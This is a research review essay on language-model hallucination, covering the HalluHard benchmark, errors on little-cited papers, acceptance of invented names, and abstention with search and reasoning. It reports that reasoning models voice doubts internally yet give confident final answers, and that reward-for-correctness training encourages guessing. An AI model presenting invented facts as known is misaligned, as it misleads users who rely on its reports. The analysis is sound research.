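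The study therefore can't explain by itself why HalluHard's models declined questions about invented items more often than questions about real ones. A model that can't recall a fact can either abstain or make something up, whether or not it has encoded the fact. Encoding would explain this difference only if it made a model more likely to answer even when recall fails.

People have a similar experience when a word is on the tip of their tongue, and they can often predict that they would recognise an answer they can't produce. Calderon and colleagues draw this comparison without claiming that models work the same way. Their multiple-choice results show that models can pick out answers they fail to produce, but not that this ability affects whether they answer. A version of WikiProfile that allowed abstention could show whether models abstain equally often on facts they encoded but can't recall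 and facts they never encoded. If they did, failed recall might still explain why their answers about real items are wrong, but not why they answer instead of abstaining.

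## Whether errors rise as subjects become more obscure

The guessing, recognition and recall accounts all depend on models doing worse on obscure subjects than on famous ones. HalluHard's short questions could not show this, because none of them were about famous subjects. Other researchers have checked whether errors fall as subjects become better known.

The earliest evidence comes from models that are now several generations old. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues found that models of up to 176 billion parameters answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 when they measured a subject's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page, and *WildHallucinations* (2024) reported more hallucinations about subjects that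 have no Wikipedia page. In WikiProfile, Gemini 3 Pro still recalled rare facts less well than common ones.

### Errors by citation count

*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence, from a test of whether language models can name who wrote a scientific paper. The researchers sampled 9,108 papers from 1.92 million English-language papers published up to 2019, taking up to 100 for each combination of eight scientific fields and 13 citation ranges. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received each paper's title and year and had to list its authors without searching the web. The instructions did not include the option to answer "I don't know".

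The main error rate is the number of wrong and missing names divided by the number of distinct names across the true and generated lists. If a paper's authors are A, B and C and the model answers A, B and D, one name is wrong and one is missing out of four, so the error rate is 50%. For papers with at most two citations, the average error rate exceeded 98% for every model. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 36.4% for GPT-4o, 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Errors fell as citation counts rose in all eight fields for all three models.

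Zhong and colleagues also estimated how often a sample of 6,048 papers appears online. They recorded the number of Google results for each title with its full author list, and searched the open training text of the model OLMo 2 for the title with the first author. The table shows the average counts alongside the share of wrong names among those the three models gave.

| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | Names that were wrong | Google results | Matches in training text |
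|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98.1% | 3.2 | 0.02 |
| 9–16 | 12.0% | 95.4% | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| 33–64 | 10.7% | 93.2% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 85.5% | 4.3 | 11 |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70.2% | 23 | 34 |
| 2,049–4,096 | 0.03% | 48.2% | 83 | 124 |
| Over 4,096 | 0.01% | 23.9% | 282 | 661 |

(The Google averages leave out the highest fifth of results in each range, because short titles match unrelated pages. An uncited paper called "Is this tragic or comic" returned 49.3 million results.)

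The share of wrong names drops by only 5 points between the least-cited papers and those with 33–64 citations, then by another 69 points between those and the most-cited papers. The number of Google results is also flat over the lower range, so a paper with 50 citations may be hardly more visible online than one with none. The real papers in HalluHard's 350 short questions all had fewer than 50 citations, so they fall in this range. Most of the scientific literature does too, and even an ordinary paper is therefore an obscure subject for these models. Of the 1.92 million papers, 79% have fewer than 33 citations.

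The experiment measures how often models are wrong when they have to answer. A model that could decline might hallucinate much less on uncited papers, perhaps even less than on papers with a few hundred citations. The study therefore supports the claim that models know less about obscure papers, but it can't show what level of obscurity would lead to the most hallucinations if models could decline.

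### What the models retain about uncited papers

In a second test, GPT-4o had to choose each paper's author list from four options. For papers with at most two citations, it chose correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the errors are retrieval failures. If so, the recall account would extend to subjects far more obscure than WikiProfile's.

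However, a model may be able to pick out the true author list without knowing the paper, because the three wrong lists were names drawn at random from the same field and may look less like a real research group. In a harder version, each wrong list kept the first author and replaced one other name with a real collaborator of that author. GPT-4o's score on the least-cited papers fell to about 65% on this version.

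Even this version leaves a clue for papers with three or more authors. Suppose the true authors are A, B and C, and the wrong options are A, D, C; A, B, E; and A, B, F. A model could find the right list by choosing the most common name in each position, without having learned anything about the paper. Papers with two authors would be a better test, because the wrong options could differ only in the second name.

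The team also looked for a signal of prominence inside two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They used a simple statistical model to predict the logarithm of the paper's citation count from the activations at the end of the question, before any answer. It explained about 60% of the variation for both models, compared with 13% for a prediction from the title's wording alone. This is evidence for the recognition account, because it suggests that a paper's title can produce a graded signal of familiarity. It doesn't show that the signal would control refusals, since the models had to answer every question.

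### References that the model chooses

Several studies let the model pick the references, which makes the effect of obscurity harder to measure. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

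Niimi scored these outcomes as 2, 1 and 0 and split the references at the median of 818 citations. The more-cited half averaged 1.245 and the less-cited half 0.725. But fabricated papers have no citations, so all 17 presumably fell into the less-cited half. Without them, that half would average about 1.09, and the gap would shrink from 0.52 to about 0.16.

The stronger result comes from 81 references to real papers. The similarity between the generated reference and the true one rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. Niimi estimates that recall starts to replace invention at about 90 citations and that references become almost perfect at 1,248. Both thresholds are rough, and the upper one is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of nearly perfect references.

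When models choose which papers to cite, they also favour famous work. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Algaba and colleagues asked three models to fill in missing references in 166 machine-learning papers. The real papers that the models suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited. An obscure paper that a model suggests may be one it learned unusually well, which would make obscure papers look easier to cite correctly than they are.

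Comparing topics avoids some of these problems, because how well known a topic is doesn't depend on whether the references are real. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one general and one on digital treatments.

| Disorder | Amount of research | References that were fabricated | Real references with no errors |
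|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | High | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | Moderate | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | Low | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

The best-studied disorder had far fewer fabricated references, but the other two were almost equal. On digital treatments, GPT-4o fabricated 46% of its references for binge eating disorder, which has about a dozen trials of such treatments, and only 24% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has fewer. The 176 references come from only six replies, which is one reason for caution. Linardon and colleagues treated each reference as independent when they tested the differences, but once GPT-4o invents one reference in a reply, it may well invent more. The prompts also asked for at least 20 references per review, which makes invention more likely where there is little to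 cite.

### Four programming languages

For each programming language in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues give the share of replies with at least one coding hallucination. These figures allow a comparison that doesn't rely on citation counts.

| Model | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.7% | 47.3% | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 30.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.3% | 21.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
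| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 29.3% | 23.3% |
| Mean of all 17 configurations | 35.2% | 45.1% | 53.2% | 54.2% |

The averages fit the idea that models make more mistakes in languages they have seen less of, but the results for individual models fit it less well. GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly better in R than in Python, although the difference is only about one reply if its 600 replies were evenly divided among the languages. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Elixir than in R or Scala, even though Elixir is probably the least used of the four languages. HalluHard gives no figures for how much code in each language the models trained on, so the ranking by obscurity is based on general impressions of popularity.

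The languages differ in other ways that could produce the same ranking. A programmer can install a Python or R package by name alone. Scala and Elixir projects usually specify a version too, and Scala projects also name the organisation that publishes the package. HalluHard counts a nonexistent version as a hallucination, and one error is enough to fail a reply. A Scala answer can therefore fail in more ways than a Python answer, even if the model is equally familiar with both languages.

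Some requests may also be impossible to meet. Python probably has five libraries for a particular networking job, but a less popular language may have only two, and a model that tried to list five would have to invent three. Fan and colleagues do not say whether they checked that enough suitable libraries existed, or whether the tasks were equally hard in each language.

The judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, may also be less reliable in the smaller languages. It has to decide whether a function exists, and if it finds little documentation for an Elixir package, it might label a real function as invented. The human checks of HalluHard's judging covered research and legal claims but no code. When GPT-5-mini was itself tested, it made errors in 36.0% of Python replies and 64.0% of Elixir replies, which is a reason to check its verdicts on Elixir separately.

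### Famous works with obscure contents

A famous subject can have details that hardly anyone writes about. Fan and colleagues suggest that this explains two patterns in the main benchmark. Models misdescribed the contents of papers more often than they got the references wrong, and they invented functions more often than packages. Paper titles and function names appear all over the web, whereas the details of a paper or the exact behaviour of a function usually appear only in the full source. If this is right, obscurity is a property of individual facts more than of whole subjects.

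The two patterns are weak evidence that errors rise with obscurity, because both have simpler explanations. A program typically calls many more functions than it imports packages, so a model has more chances to invent a function. HalluHard's rules also count every faulty reference as a content failure, so content failures must be at least as common as faulty references.

Studies of single references provide better support. In Niimi's sample, GPT-4.1 became more accurate on titles and first authors at fairly low citation counts, but its accuracy on co-authors and journals stayed near zero until about 1,000 citations. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern within author lists. Among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth 70.5%. People often cite a paper by its first author followed by "et al.", so the later names appear much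 less often in ordinary text.

Niimi also found that citation count made almost no difference to whether GPT-4.1 gave the right year, and suggests that the model estimates the year from the topic. GPT-4.1 may instead have copied the year from the prompt, in which Niimi asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four errors that Niimi prints in detail give the year as 2023, although the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

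Medical codes are an extreme case of an obscure detail attached to a familiar subject. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had three models assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts, to phrases in hospital notes. When the researchers marked the phrases in advance, 13.6% to 19.3% of the models' codes did not exist. The models invented codes almost as often for common concepts as for rare ones, and the correlation between a concept's frequency and its share of invented codes was only −0.04.

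This is weaker evidence against any effect of obscurity than it appears, because the frequencies come from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not from training data. Doctors constantly write "hypertension" but seldom write its code number beside it, so a model could be very familiar with the condition and have rarely seen the code.

The measure also leaves out most mistakes. About 14% of GPT-5.2's codes did not exist and 30% were correct, so roughly 56% were real codes for the wrong concept. Those errors might be more common for rare concepts. Born and colleagues work for a company with a competing coding system, so they have an interest in showing that general models code badly, but no obvious interest in how errors relate to frequency.

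### What citation counts leave out

Zhong and colleagues used citation counts to estimate how often a paper appeared in a model's training data. They could check this only indirectly, because none of their three main models has public training data. They also searched OLMo 2's training text, but the search missed many mentions. More than half of the papers with 2,049–4,096 citations had no match, although about half of the authors that models listed for such papers were correct. Capitalising each word of the title in the search reduced the average for the most-cited papers from 661 matches to 18. The upward trend is probably real, but the individual counts are too unreliable to show how many times a paper must appear for a model to learn it.

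The amount of text available about a paper also depends on its field. In the author experiment, the physics papers had 297 citations on average and the medical papers 659, yet GPT-4o's error rate was 85.0% in physics and 90.6% in medicine. Physicists often post free copies of their papers, which may give models more text to learn from. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found preprints of 112 of 250 quantum computing papers but only one of 250 medical papers.

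Zhong and colleagues removed about two million records because their titles were not in English. A subject that is obscure in English may be well documented in another language, and an experiment restricted to English titles can't show whether models make fewer errors on such subjects.

New papers have few citations because people have had little time to cite them, so age is easy to confuse with obscurity. Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models with web search for the full reference to 931 papers. The models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones published between 2015 and 2025, and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. In three of the four fields, the little-cited and recent papers both had median citation counts between 0 and 7, so citations alone can't account for the 17-point difference between them. Most of the recent papers appeared after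 the models' knowledge cutoffs, and search engines had had less time to index them.

*GhostCite* (2026) reports a larger effect of age. The share of generated references that were hallucinated rises from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. But a fabricated reference has no true publication date, only the year the model wrote. If models tend to put recent years on invented papers, the rate for recent years will be high regardless of how much they know about real papers from those years.

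The author experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because all its papers date from 2019 or earlier. Zhong and colleagues also adjusted for publication year, field, title length and number of authors. After these adjustments, each doubling of a paper's citations still reduced the odds of an error by 34–36%. An error rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. One doubling would reduce the odds to about 12 to 1, an error rate of 92.5%, and four doublings would reduce the rate to about 77%. Age and these simple measures of difficulty therefore don't account for the pattern.

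Whether a model gets a fact right can depend on how common rival facts are, as well as how common the fact itself is. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) trained models from scratch on controlled data and found that errors increased as a rival fact became more popular relative to the correct one. Niimi's error involving the most-cited paper looks like an example. GPT-4.1 attributed "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote two famous papers with similar titles but not that one. The real paper that Niimi matched it to has 19,612 citations, so the mistake is hard to explain by a lack of exposure. A model may make the same kind of mistake about an obscure paper if a famous paper has a similar title.

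### A test with known counts

A better test would use a model whose training data are public and count how often each answer appears there. The main tools already exist. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counted names in Dolma, an open training corpus, and tested the related OLMo 2 models. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a corpus of 3.6 billion word fragments in which people, places and other entities are already labelled. About a million of these entities have a single hyperlink pointing to them, and 13,000 have more than 1,000. The labels link different names for the same entity, so a search is less likely to miss a mention because its spelling or capitalisation differs.

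The count should cover passages that contain both the subject and the answer. A paper's title might appear 500 times in reference lists and its DOI only twice, so a question about the DOI would belong with the facts that appear twice. Researchers could ask the same types of question about facts that appear never, once, 2–10 times, 11–100 times, 101–1,000 times and more than 1,000 times. The facts that never appear should include some about real things that became public after the training data ended and some about invented things. With 400 questions in each group, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be at most about 7 percentage points.

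*PhantomBench* (2026) comes close to this design. It compares how often models abstain on nonexistent concepts, rare concepts with at most 15 matches in its frequency estimates, and common concepts with at least 500. It leaves out concepts between 15 and 500 matches, which a model might know enough about to answer but still make many mistakes.

The models would need to be free to decline, and the researchers would have to report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. If obscurity simply increases hallucination, wrong answers will become more common as the count falls, all the way to zero. If Fan and colleagues are right about a dangerous middle zone, wrong answers will peak somewhere above zero and be rarer at zero, where the model declines more often.

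Counting mentions in the training data would not remove every difference in difficulty, because people write more about some kinds of fact than others. Researchers could avoid this problem by adding invented facts to the training data and deciding at random how often each appears. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) shows that this is practical. The researchers continued the training of existing models on 40 sentences about each of 100 fictional people, and varied how unevenly names and keywords appeared together. The models' preferences shifted towards the more frequent pairings in all nine runs, and the shift was about ten times as large in Ministral as in Llama. To test HalluHard's claim, researchers would instead vary the number of sentences about each person from none to thousands, then ask about all of them in the same words.

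## Whether models decline when the thing does not exist

HalluHard's contrast also depends on models declining questions about things that don't exist. Models often declined in its short test, but other tests give very different rates. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o treated 19% of one set of invented names as real and 66% of another. The rate depends on how researchers make up the names, what they ask about them, and how readily a model declines questions of any kind.

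### Recombined names and wholly invented ones

Bang and colleagues created one set of 8,000 names, such as "Penapis lusitanica", by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They checked each name against the database its parts came from. For the other set, language models made up 1,950 businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Two models proposed names and a third combined them, and the team searched the web to make sure nothing matched.

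The questions asked for a description, for example "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" A reply that treated the thing as real counted as a false acceptance. On average, the 13 models accepted 58% of the recombined names and 24% of the wholly invented ones. Every model accepted more of the recombined names. (The paper's discussion states the opposite at one point, but its tables are consistent.)

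HalluLens also tested the same models on 5,000 short questions about real facts from Wikipedia. Subtracting the questions that each model declined or answered correctly leaves the share it got wrong, which allows a rough version of HalluHard's comparison. The figures are percentages of all questions in each set.

| Model | Real facts, declined | Real facts, wrong | Recombined names, accepted | Wholly invented names, accepted |
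|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 8.2 | 19.8 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 24.4 | 60.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 43.3 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9 | 65.6 | 48.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1 | 74.7 | 90.9 | 76.1 |

Eleven of the 13 models gave wrong answers about real facts more often than they accepted wholly invented names as real, which is the order HalluHard found. The exceptions were the two Mistral models. With recombined names, the order reverses for ten of the 13, though only barely for one of them. HalluHard's invented paintings and papers are more like the wholly invented names, so its result fits that part of HalluLens. But the comparison is loose, because the questions about real things asked for one specific fact while those about nonexistent things asked for a description, and many of the Wikipedia facts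 were not obscure.

The table also shows why a low acceptance rate can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few invented names, but it also declined 83% of questions about real facts. GPT-4o accepted more invented names but declined only 4% of the questions about real facts. *PhantomBench* similarly found that models that often abstained on a different set of invented concepts also abstained relatively often on real ones.

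### Invented shops in real cities

Fan and colleagues write that HalluLens made a similar observation to theirs, and report that it found a model has enough knowledge to identify things that don't exist. The acceptance rates don't support such a general claim. The wording appears to come from a narrower result about the cities and countries where Bang and colleagues set their invented businesses and events.

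Bang and colleagues sorted these places into three groups by how often the names occur in books. Models accepted invented businesses or events most often for places in the middle group. (One passage in the paper has "least often", but the appendix and the explanation both support "most often".) They suggest that a model can detect that it has little information about a rarely mentioned place, and has enough information about a famous one to tell that the business or event isn't real. On their account, a model is less able to judge how much information it has about places in the middle group, so it declines less often.

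This resembles the "dangerous middle zone" in HalluHard, but here only the city or country is familiar, because every business and event was invented. It is some evidence that models are more likely to answer when part of the question is familiar, but it doesn't show that they treat an obscure real painting differently from an invented one. The explanation for famous places is also doubtful, since few models can have learned enough about Hong Kong's bookstores to rule out one called Storyhouse.

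### Reasoning and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers abstention more broadly. It tests 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail, ask for an opinion, concern recent events or have no known answer. The main score is the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

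Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. False premises were among the problems models persistently struggled with. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, the team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on: a DeepSeek R1 version of Llama 3.3 70B with the original, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on mathematics, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. Doubts often appeared in the reasoning text but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem is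 unsolvable, yet fail to abstain.

The team also tested versions of the Tülu 3 model saved after successive stages of post-training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question while the model learned from example replies and from preferences between replies, then fell when training rewarded answers that a program could check. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. It is more direct evidence than a change of instructions because the training itself changed.

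But many of these questions test something different from HalluHard's. Kirichenko and colleagues made their own mathematics sets by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems, and reasoning models often made up the missing information. These problems contain no unfamiliar names, so a signal that triggers refusal for such names would not help. A model could therefore do badly on AbstentionBench and still decline most questions about invented paintings. The benchmark also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 abstained more with thinking in HalluHard. Both of its main reasoning comparisons used open models, and changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

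### An invented detail in a medical question

People can also ask a realistic question that contains one invented detail. Omar and colleagues reported in *Communications Medicine* in 2025 that models supporting clinical decisions are "highly vulnerable" to such attacks. Fan and colleagues note that the study also found that setting the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in how a model picks each fragment of text, did not significantly reduce hallucinations.

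A newer test includes Claude Opus 4.5, which HalluHard also tested. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models without web search. Twenty of the questions were about an invented subject. Another 25 included an invented detail, such as a nonexistent bracket system listed among real ones or a made-up reference credited to a real author.

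Only 50 of the 225 replies to these 45 questions expressed any uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 42% of its replies and Llama 3.3 70B in 9%. On this evidence, even a model that HalluHard tested often answers questions about invented things without hedging. These figures may understate how often the models identified something as invented, because the study detected uncertainty with a list of 36 phrase patterns, and a firm statement that an appliance doesn't exist might match none of them.

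Allaf and Ozcan also counted replies that could change a patient's treatment, mostly unhedged accounts of protocols that don't exist. The rate was 24.8% when the invention was a detail of the question and 29.0% when it was the subject. They conclude that the two kinds of question had almost the same results, but there were few questions of each kind. If the five models' replies to each question are treated as one observation, the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points. The measure also counts invented protocols but not invented appliances or people, so the two rates could be similar even if models accepted one kind of invention more readily.

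### The question and the name

Models are more likely to accept an invented concept when the question assumes it exists. *PhantomBench* contains more than 60,000 such concepts, including the disease "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Battle for Wagner", none of which occurs in a training corpus of over 2 trillion word fragments. Six widely used open models failed to abstain in 16.2% of replies when asked whether such a thing exists, and in 33.4% when asked what it means. The overall rate differed even more between models, at 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

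HalluHard's published questions about invented items also presuppose that the thing exists, as in "Which gallery represents the artwork". That should have made models less likely to abstain, but they often did, perhaps because the questions asked for specific details. In PhantomBench, models fabricated more when asked about meaning than when asked about dates and places. A request for a description lets a model start with something safe, which a request for a paper's DOI does not. When Bang and colleagues asked about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", a Claude model replied that it belongs to the genus Koponeniella, which is clear from the name, then added that it is a flowering plant native to Mexico.

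Subject matter also strongly affects whether models decline. GPT-4o accepted 22% of HalluLens's recombined medicine names and 91% of its recombined bacteria names, although the team made both the same way. Developers probably train models to be more careful about medicines. The Gemma 2 models gave no information about any medicine, real or invented, so their perfect score on the invented ones doesn't show whether they recognised them as invented.

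HalluHard's invented names, such as "Mount Everbriar", may also sound artificial. PhantomBench partly controls for this. Two people's ratings of its invented terms and a set of rare real ones showed no significant difference in plausibility, though the invented events, places and works seemed less specific than real ones. Llama 3.1 8B still accepted few of the inventions, so a plausible name doesn't guarantee that a model will accept it.

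How often a model accepts an invented name also depends on which model invented it. Mistral Nemo accepted 75% of the names it had made up itself and a higher share of those made up by other models. Llama 3.1 405B did worse on its own names than on those from other models. HalluHard does not say how the team made up its titles and artists. If a language model suggested them, some of the tested models may have been unusually good or bad at recognising them as inventions.

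*PhantomBench* concludes that studies of abstention can use invented concepts in place of rare real ones. This seems to conflict with HalluHard, where models responded differently to the two. The papers can both be right if each model abstains more on invented concepts than on rare ones, but the models that abstain most on invented concepts also abstain most on rare ones.

### Real things that models disown

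A model that declines questions about unfamiliar names will sometimes decline questions about things that exist. The clearest case is a product released after the model's training data ended, which is as unfamiliar to the model as an invented one. "I have no record of that" is a reasonable reply in either case, but "That product does not exist" claims more than the model's knowledge supports, so it is a hallucination under HalluHard's definition.

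Benchmarks can hide the error of denying that a real thing exists. On questions about real facts, HalluLens doesn't count an attempt to correct the question as a refusal, so it scores a false denial as an ordinary wrong answer. It scores the same reply as a success when the question is about something invented. A model that denies things exist whether or not they do could therefore produce a gap like HalluHard's.

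*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared how often current models answered factual questions correctly with how often they claimed to know the facts. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claimed to know substantially fewer facts than they answered correctly. Guessing would explain part of that gap, because it alone would get 27% right. A model that knew 40% of the facts and guessed the rest would score about 56%, so it would appear to underestimate its knowledge even if it claimed to know exactly 40%.

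Two Qwen models made the opposite mistake, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but answering only 36–37% correctly. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for facts from after mid-2021, yet it kept claiming to know about events up to early 2023. These models would be more likely to accept something made up than to reject something real.

In two other recent studies, models erred mainly by accepting things that do not exist. When choosing names for an experiment on model beliefs, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) dropped five that a model had misclassified. Four were made up and the fifth was a fictional character or thing. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) had models complete "It is" with "real" or "fictional", and measured how much higher the average probability of "real" was for real names than for invented names of the same type. Training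 a model on confident documents about one nonexistent thing reduced this difference from 0.938 to 0.620, while the average for real names stayed at about 0.95. So training can make a model more likely to accept invented things without making it more likely to reject real ones. However, the high averages for real names suggest that most were familiar, and models might accept obscure ones less often.

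### A test with matched names

A better test would compare obscure real names with invented ones that look just as real. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to invent them. A program builds each name letter by letter, based on which letters tend to follow one another in real names, and the researchers remove any that match a real place, drug or disease. They could make paper titles by recombining phrases from other titles in the same field. People who can't look the names up would try to pick out the real ones, and researchers would revise the set until those guesses were no better than chance.

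The test would need three groups of perhaps 400 names each: obscure things from before the model's training data ended, real things that appeared afterwards and so are absent from the data, and invented things. The questions should differ only in the name, as in the pairs that Itai and colleagues used. Questions about the recent group should not mention dates, since a recent year can prompt a refusal. Researchers should keep the names that a model misjudges, because those are the errors they want to measure.

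They would record correct answers, wrong answers, admissions of ignorance and denials that the thing exists, counting both admissions and denials as declining. A useful summary is the share of invented items the model declines minus the share of older real items it declines. A model that declines 90% of invented items and 80% of real ones has a gap of only 10 points. A model that declines 60% of invented items and 15% of real ones accepts more inventions, but its 45-point gap shows that it is much better at telling invented items from real ones.

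A model can be right to decline a question about a real item, because it may not have the answer. To find the wrong refusals, researchers could repeat each declined question and tell the model to give its best guess. If the model then answers correctly several times in a row, it probably had the fact and should have given it. Denying that a real thing exists is wrong whether or not the model has the answer.

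If Fan and colleagues are right about traces in the training data, models will decline recent real items and invented items about equally often, and older obscure items less often. If models decline both groups of real items less often than the invented ones, something about the invented names still reveals that they are invented. If models decline all three groups equally often, the gap in HalluHard probably came from its particular titles and artists.

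## Whether search, reasoning and newer models remove the weakness

Fan and colleagues expect models to keep getting obscure facts wrong. They conclude that hallucinations are most prevalent on questions about niche facts and in detailed answers that have to cite sources. They think more computation per question and better tools for finding and reading documents can reduce the errors in detailed answers, but they write that niche facts remain "intrinsically difficult because new, niche facts continually emerge". They want models to become more aware of their own uncertainty and to check the web when a question depends on niche knowledge.

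The argument shows that models will always lack some facts, but not that they will always invent answers. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own explanation of the short-question results. A painting first shown last month is not in any current model's training data, so on that explanation a model should treat it like an invented painting and decline to answer. Hallucination would become more likely later, when the developer trains a successor on text that mentions the painting once or twice. Each round of training would teach models some facts well and others only faintly, so there would always be some that they know only faintly. Whether models guess about these depends on how well they recognise the limits of their knowledge and whether they look things up when they reach those limits.

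### Search and the two kinds of error

The paper reports results with web search for two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking. The team left out Gemini's search mode because the judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search in the interfaces the team used.

Search removed most of the faulty references on the research questions. The table gives percentages of all judged claims, and its middle column is the last column minus the first.

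| Model | Faulty reference | Sound reference, unsupported content | All content failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.3 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.5 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 45.7 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 45.2 | 51.6 |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, the whole improvement came from better references. The share of all claims that cited a real work correctly but misdescribed it hardly changed. Since search gave the model many more sound references, this means it misdescribed them less often. Among claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share fell from 64% to 48%. For Opus 4.5 it fell from 74% to 24%.

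Fan and colleagues give two reasons why content errors persist. First, many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they retrieved. A model can then copy the title and authors from a results page but has to fill in the findings from an abstract, a snippet or its own parameters. Second, Claude cited significantly more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. The team thinks this likely explains the difference between the two models.

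If so, part of Opus 4.5's advantage comes from citing sources that are easier to read. That makes sense for a question about survival analysis, which any encyclopedia covers. It would help much less with a paper that has six citations, because encyclopedias probably don't describe it and the PDF may be the only full account. The 29.5% may therefore be a poor guide to how Opus 4.5 handles obscure papers with search switched on. HalluHard's research figures can't settle this because they mix famous and little-cited papers.

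Rao and Callison-Burch's test of bibliographic references gives more direct evidence that search doesn't fully remove the weakness, at least for references. The models could search the web and still got fewer details right for little-cited papers than for highly cited ones. Fewer web pages repeat the details of an obscure paper, and a search engine may rank a better-known paper with a similar title above it.

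### Law and code

Search didn't help everywhere. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate on legal questions went from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate on coding went from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both rises are too small to show that search made things worse, because even if every claim were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points for the legal comparison and 5 for the coding one. But search clearly didn't improve these results as it did in research and medicine, where Opus 4.5's rate fell by more than 50 points.

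The paper doesn't explain either case. In law, some of the remaining errors may be the judge's mistakes, which a model can't prevent by searching more carefully. Models were instructed to give citations down to the page, and the judge fails a citation if it can't confirm every detail. When a human annotator disagreed with the judge about a legal reference, the most common cause was that the judge's search had found too little. In one example, the judge found a real decision of a US federal appeals court but rejected the citation because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers, which were correct.

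The coding result varies by language. About two thirds of Opus 4.5's increase came from Elixir, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%, or about 13 more replies out of 150. GPT-5.2-thinking improved in all four languages. Its rate fell from 35.0% to 18.0% in Elixir and from 30.0% to 11.3% in Python, so search helped about as much in Elixir, the less common language, as in Python, the most common. The gap between the two widened slightly.

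### More reasoning

Fan and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned before answering, but only on legal questions. The last column shows the estimated number of hallucinated claims, which is each rate multiplied by the number of claims.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Different references cited | Claims | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 647 | 1,267 | 588 |
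| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 798 | 1,449 | 417 |
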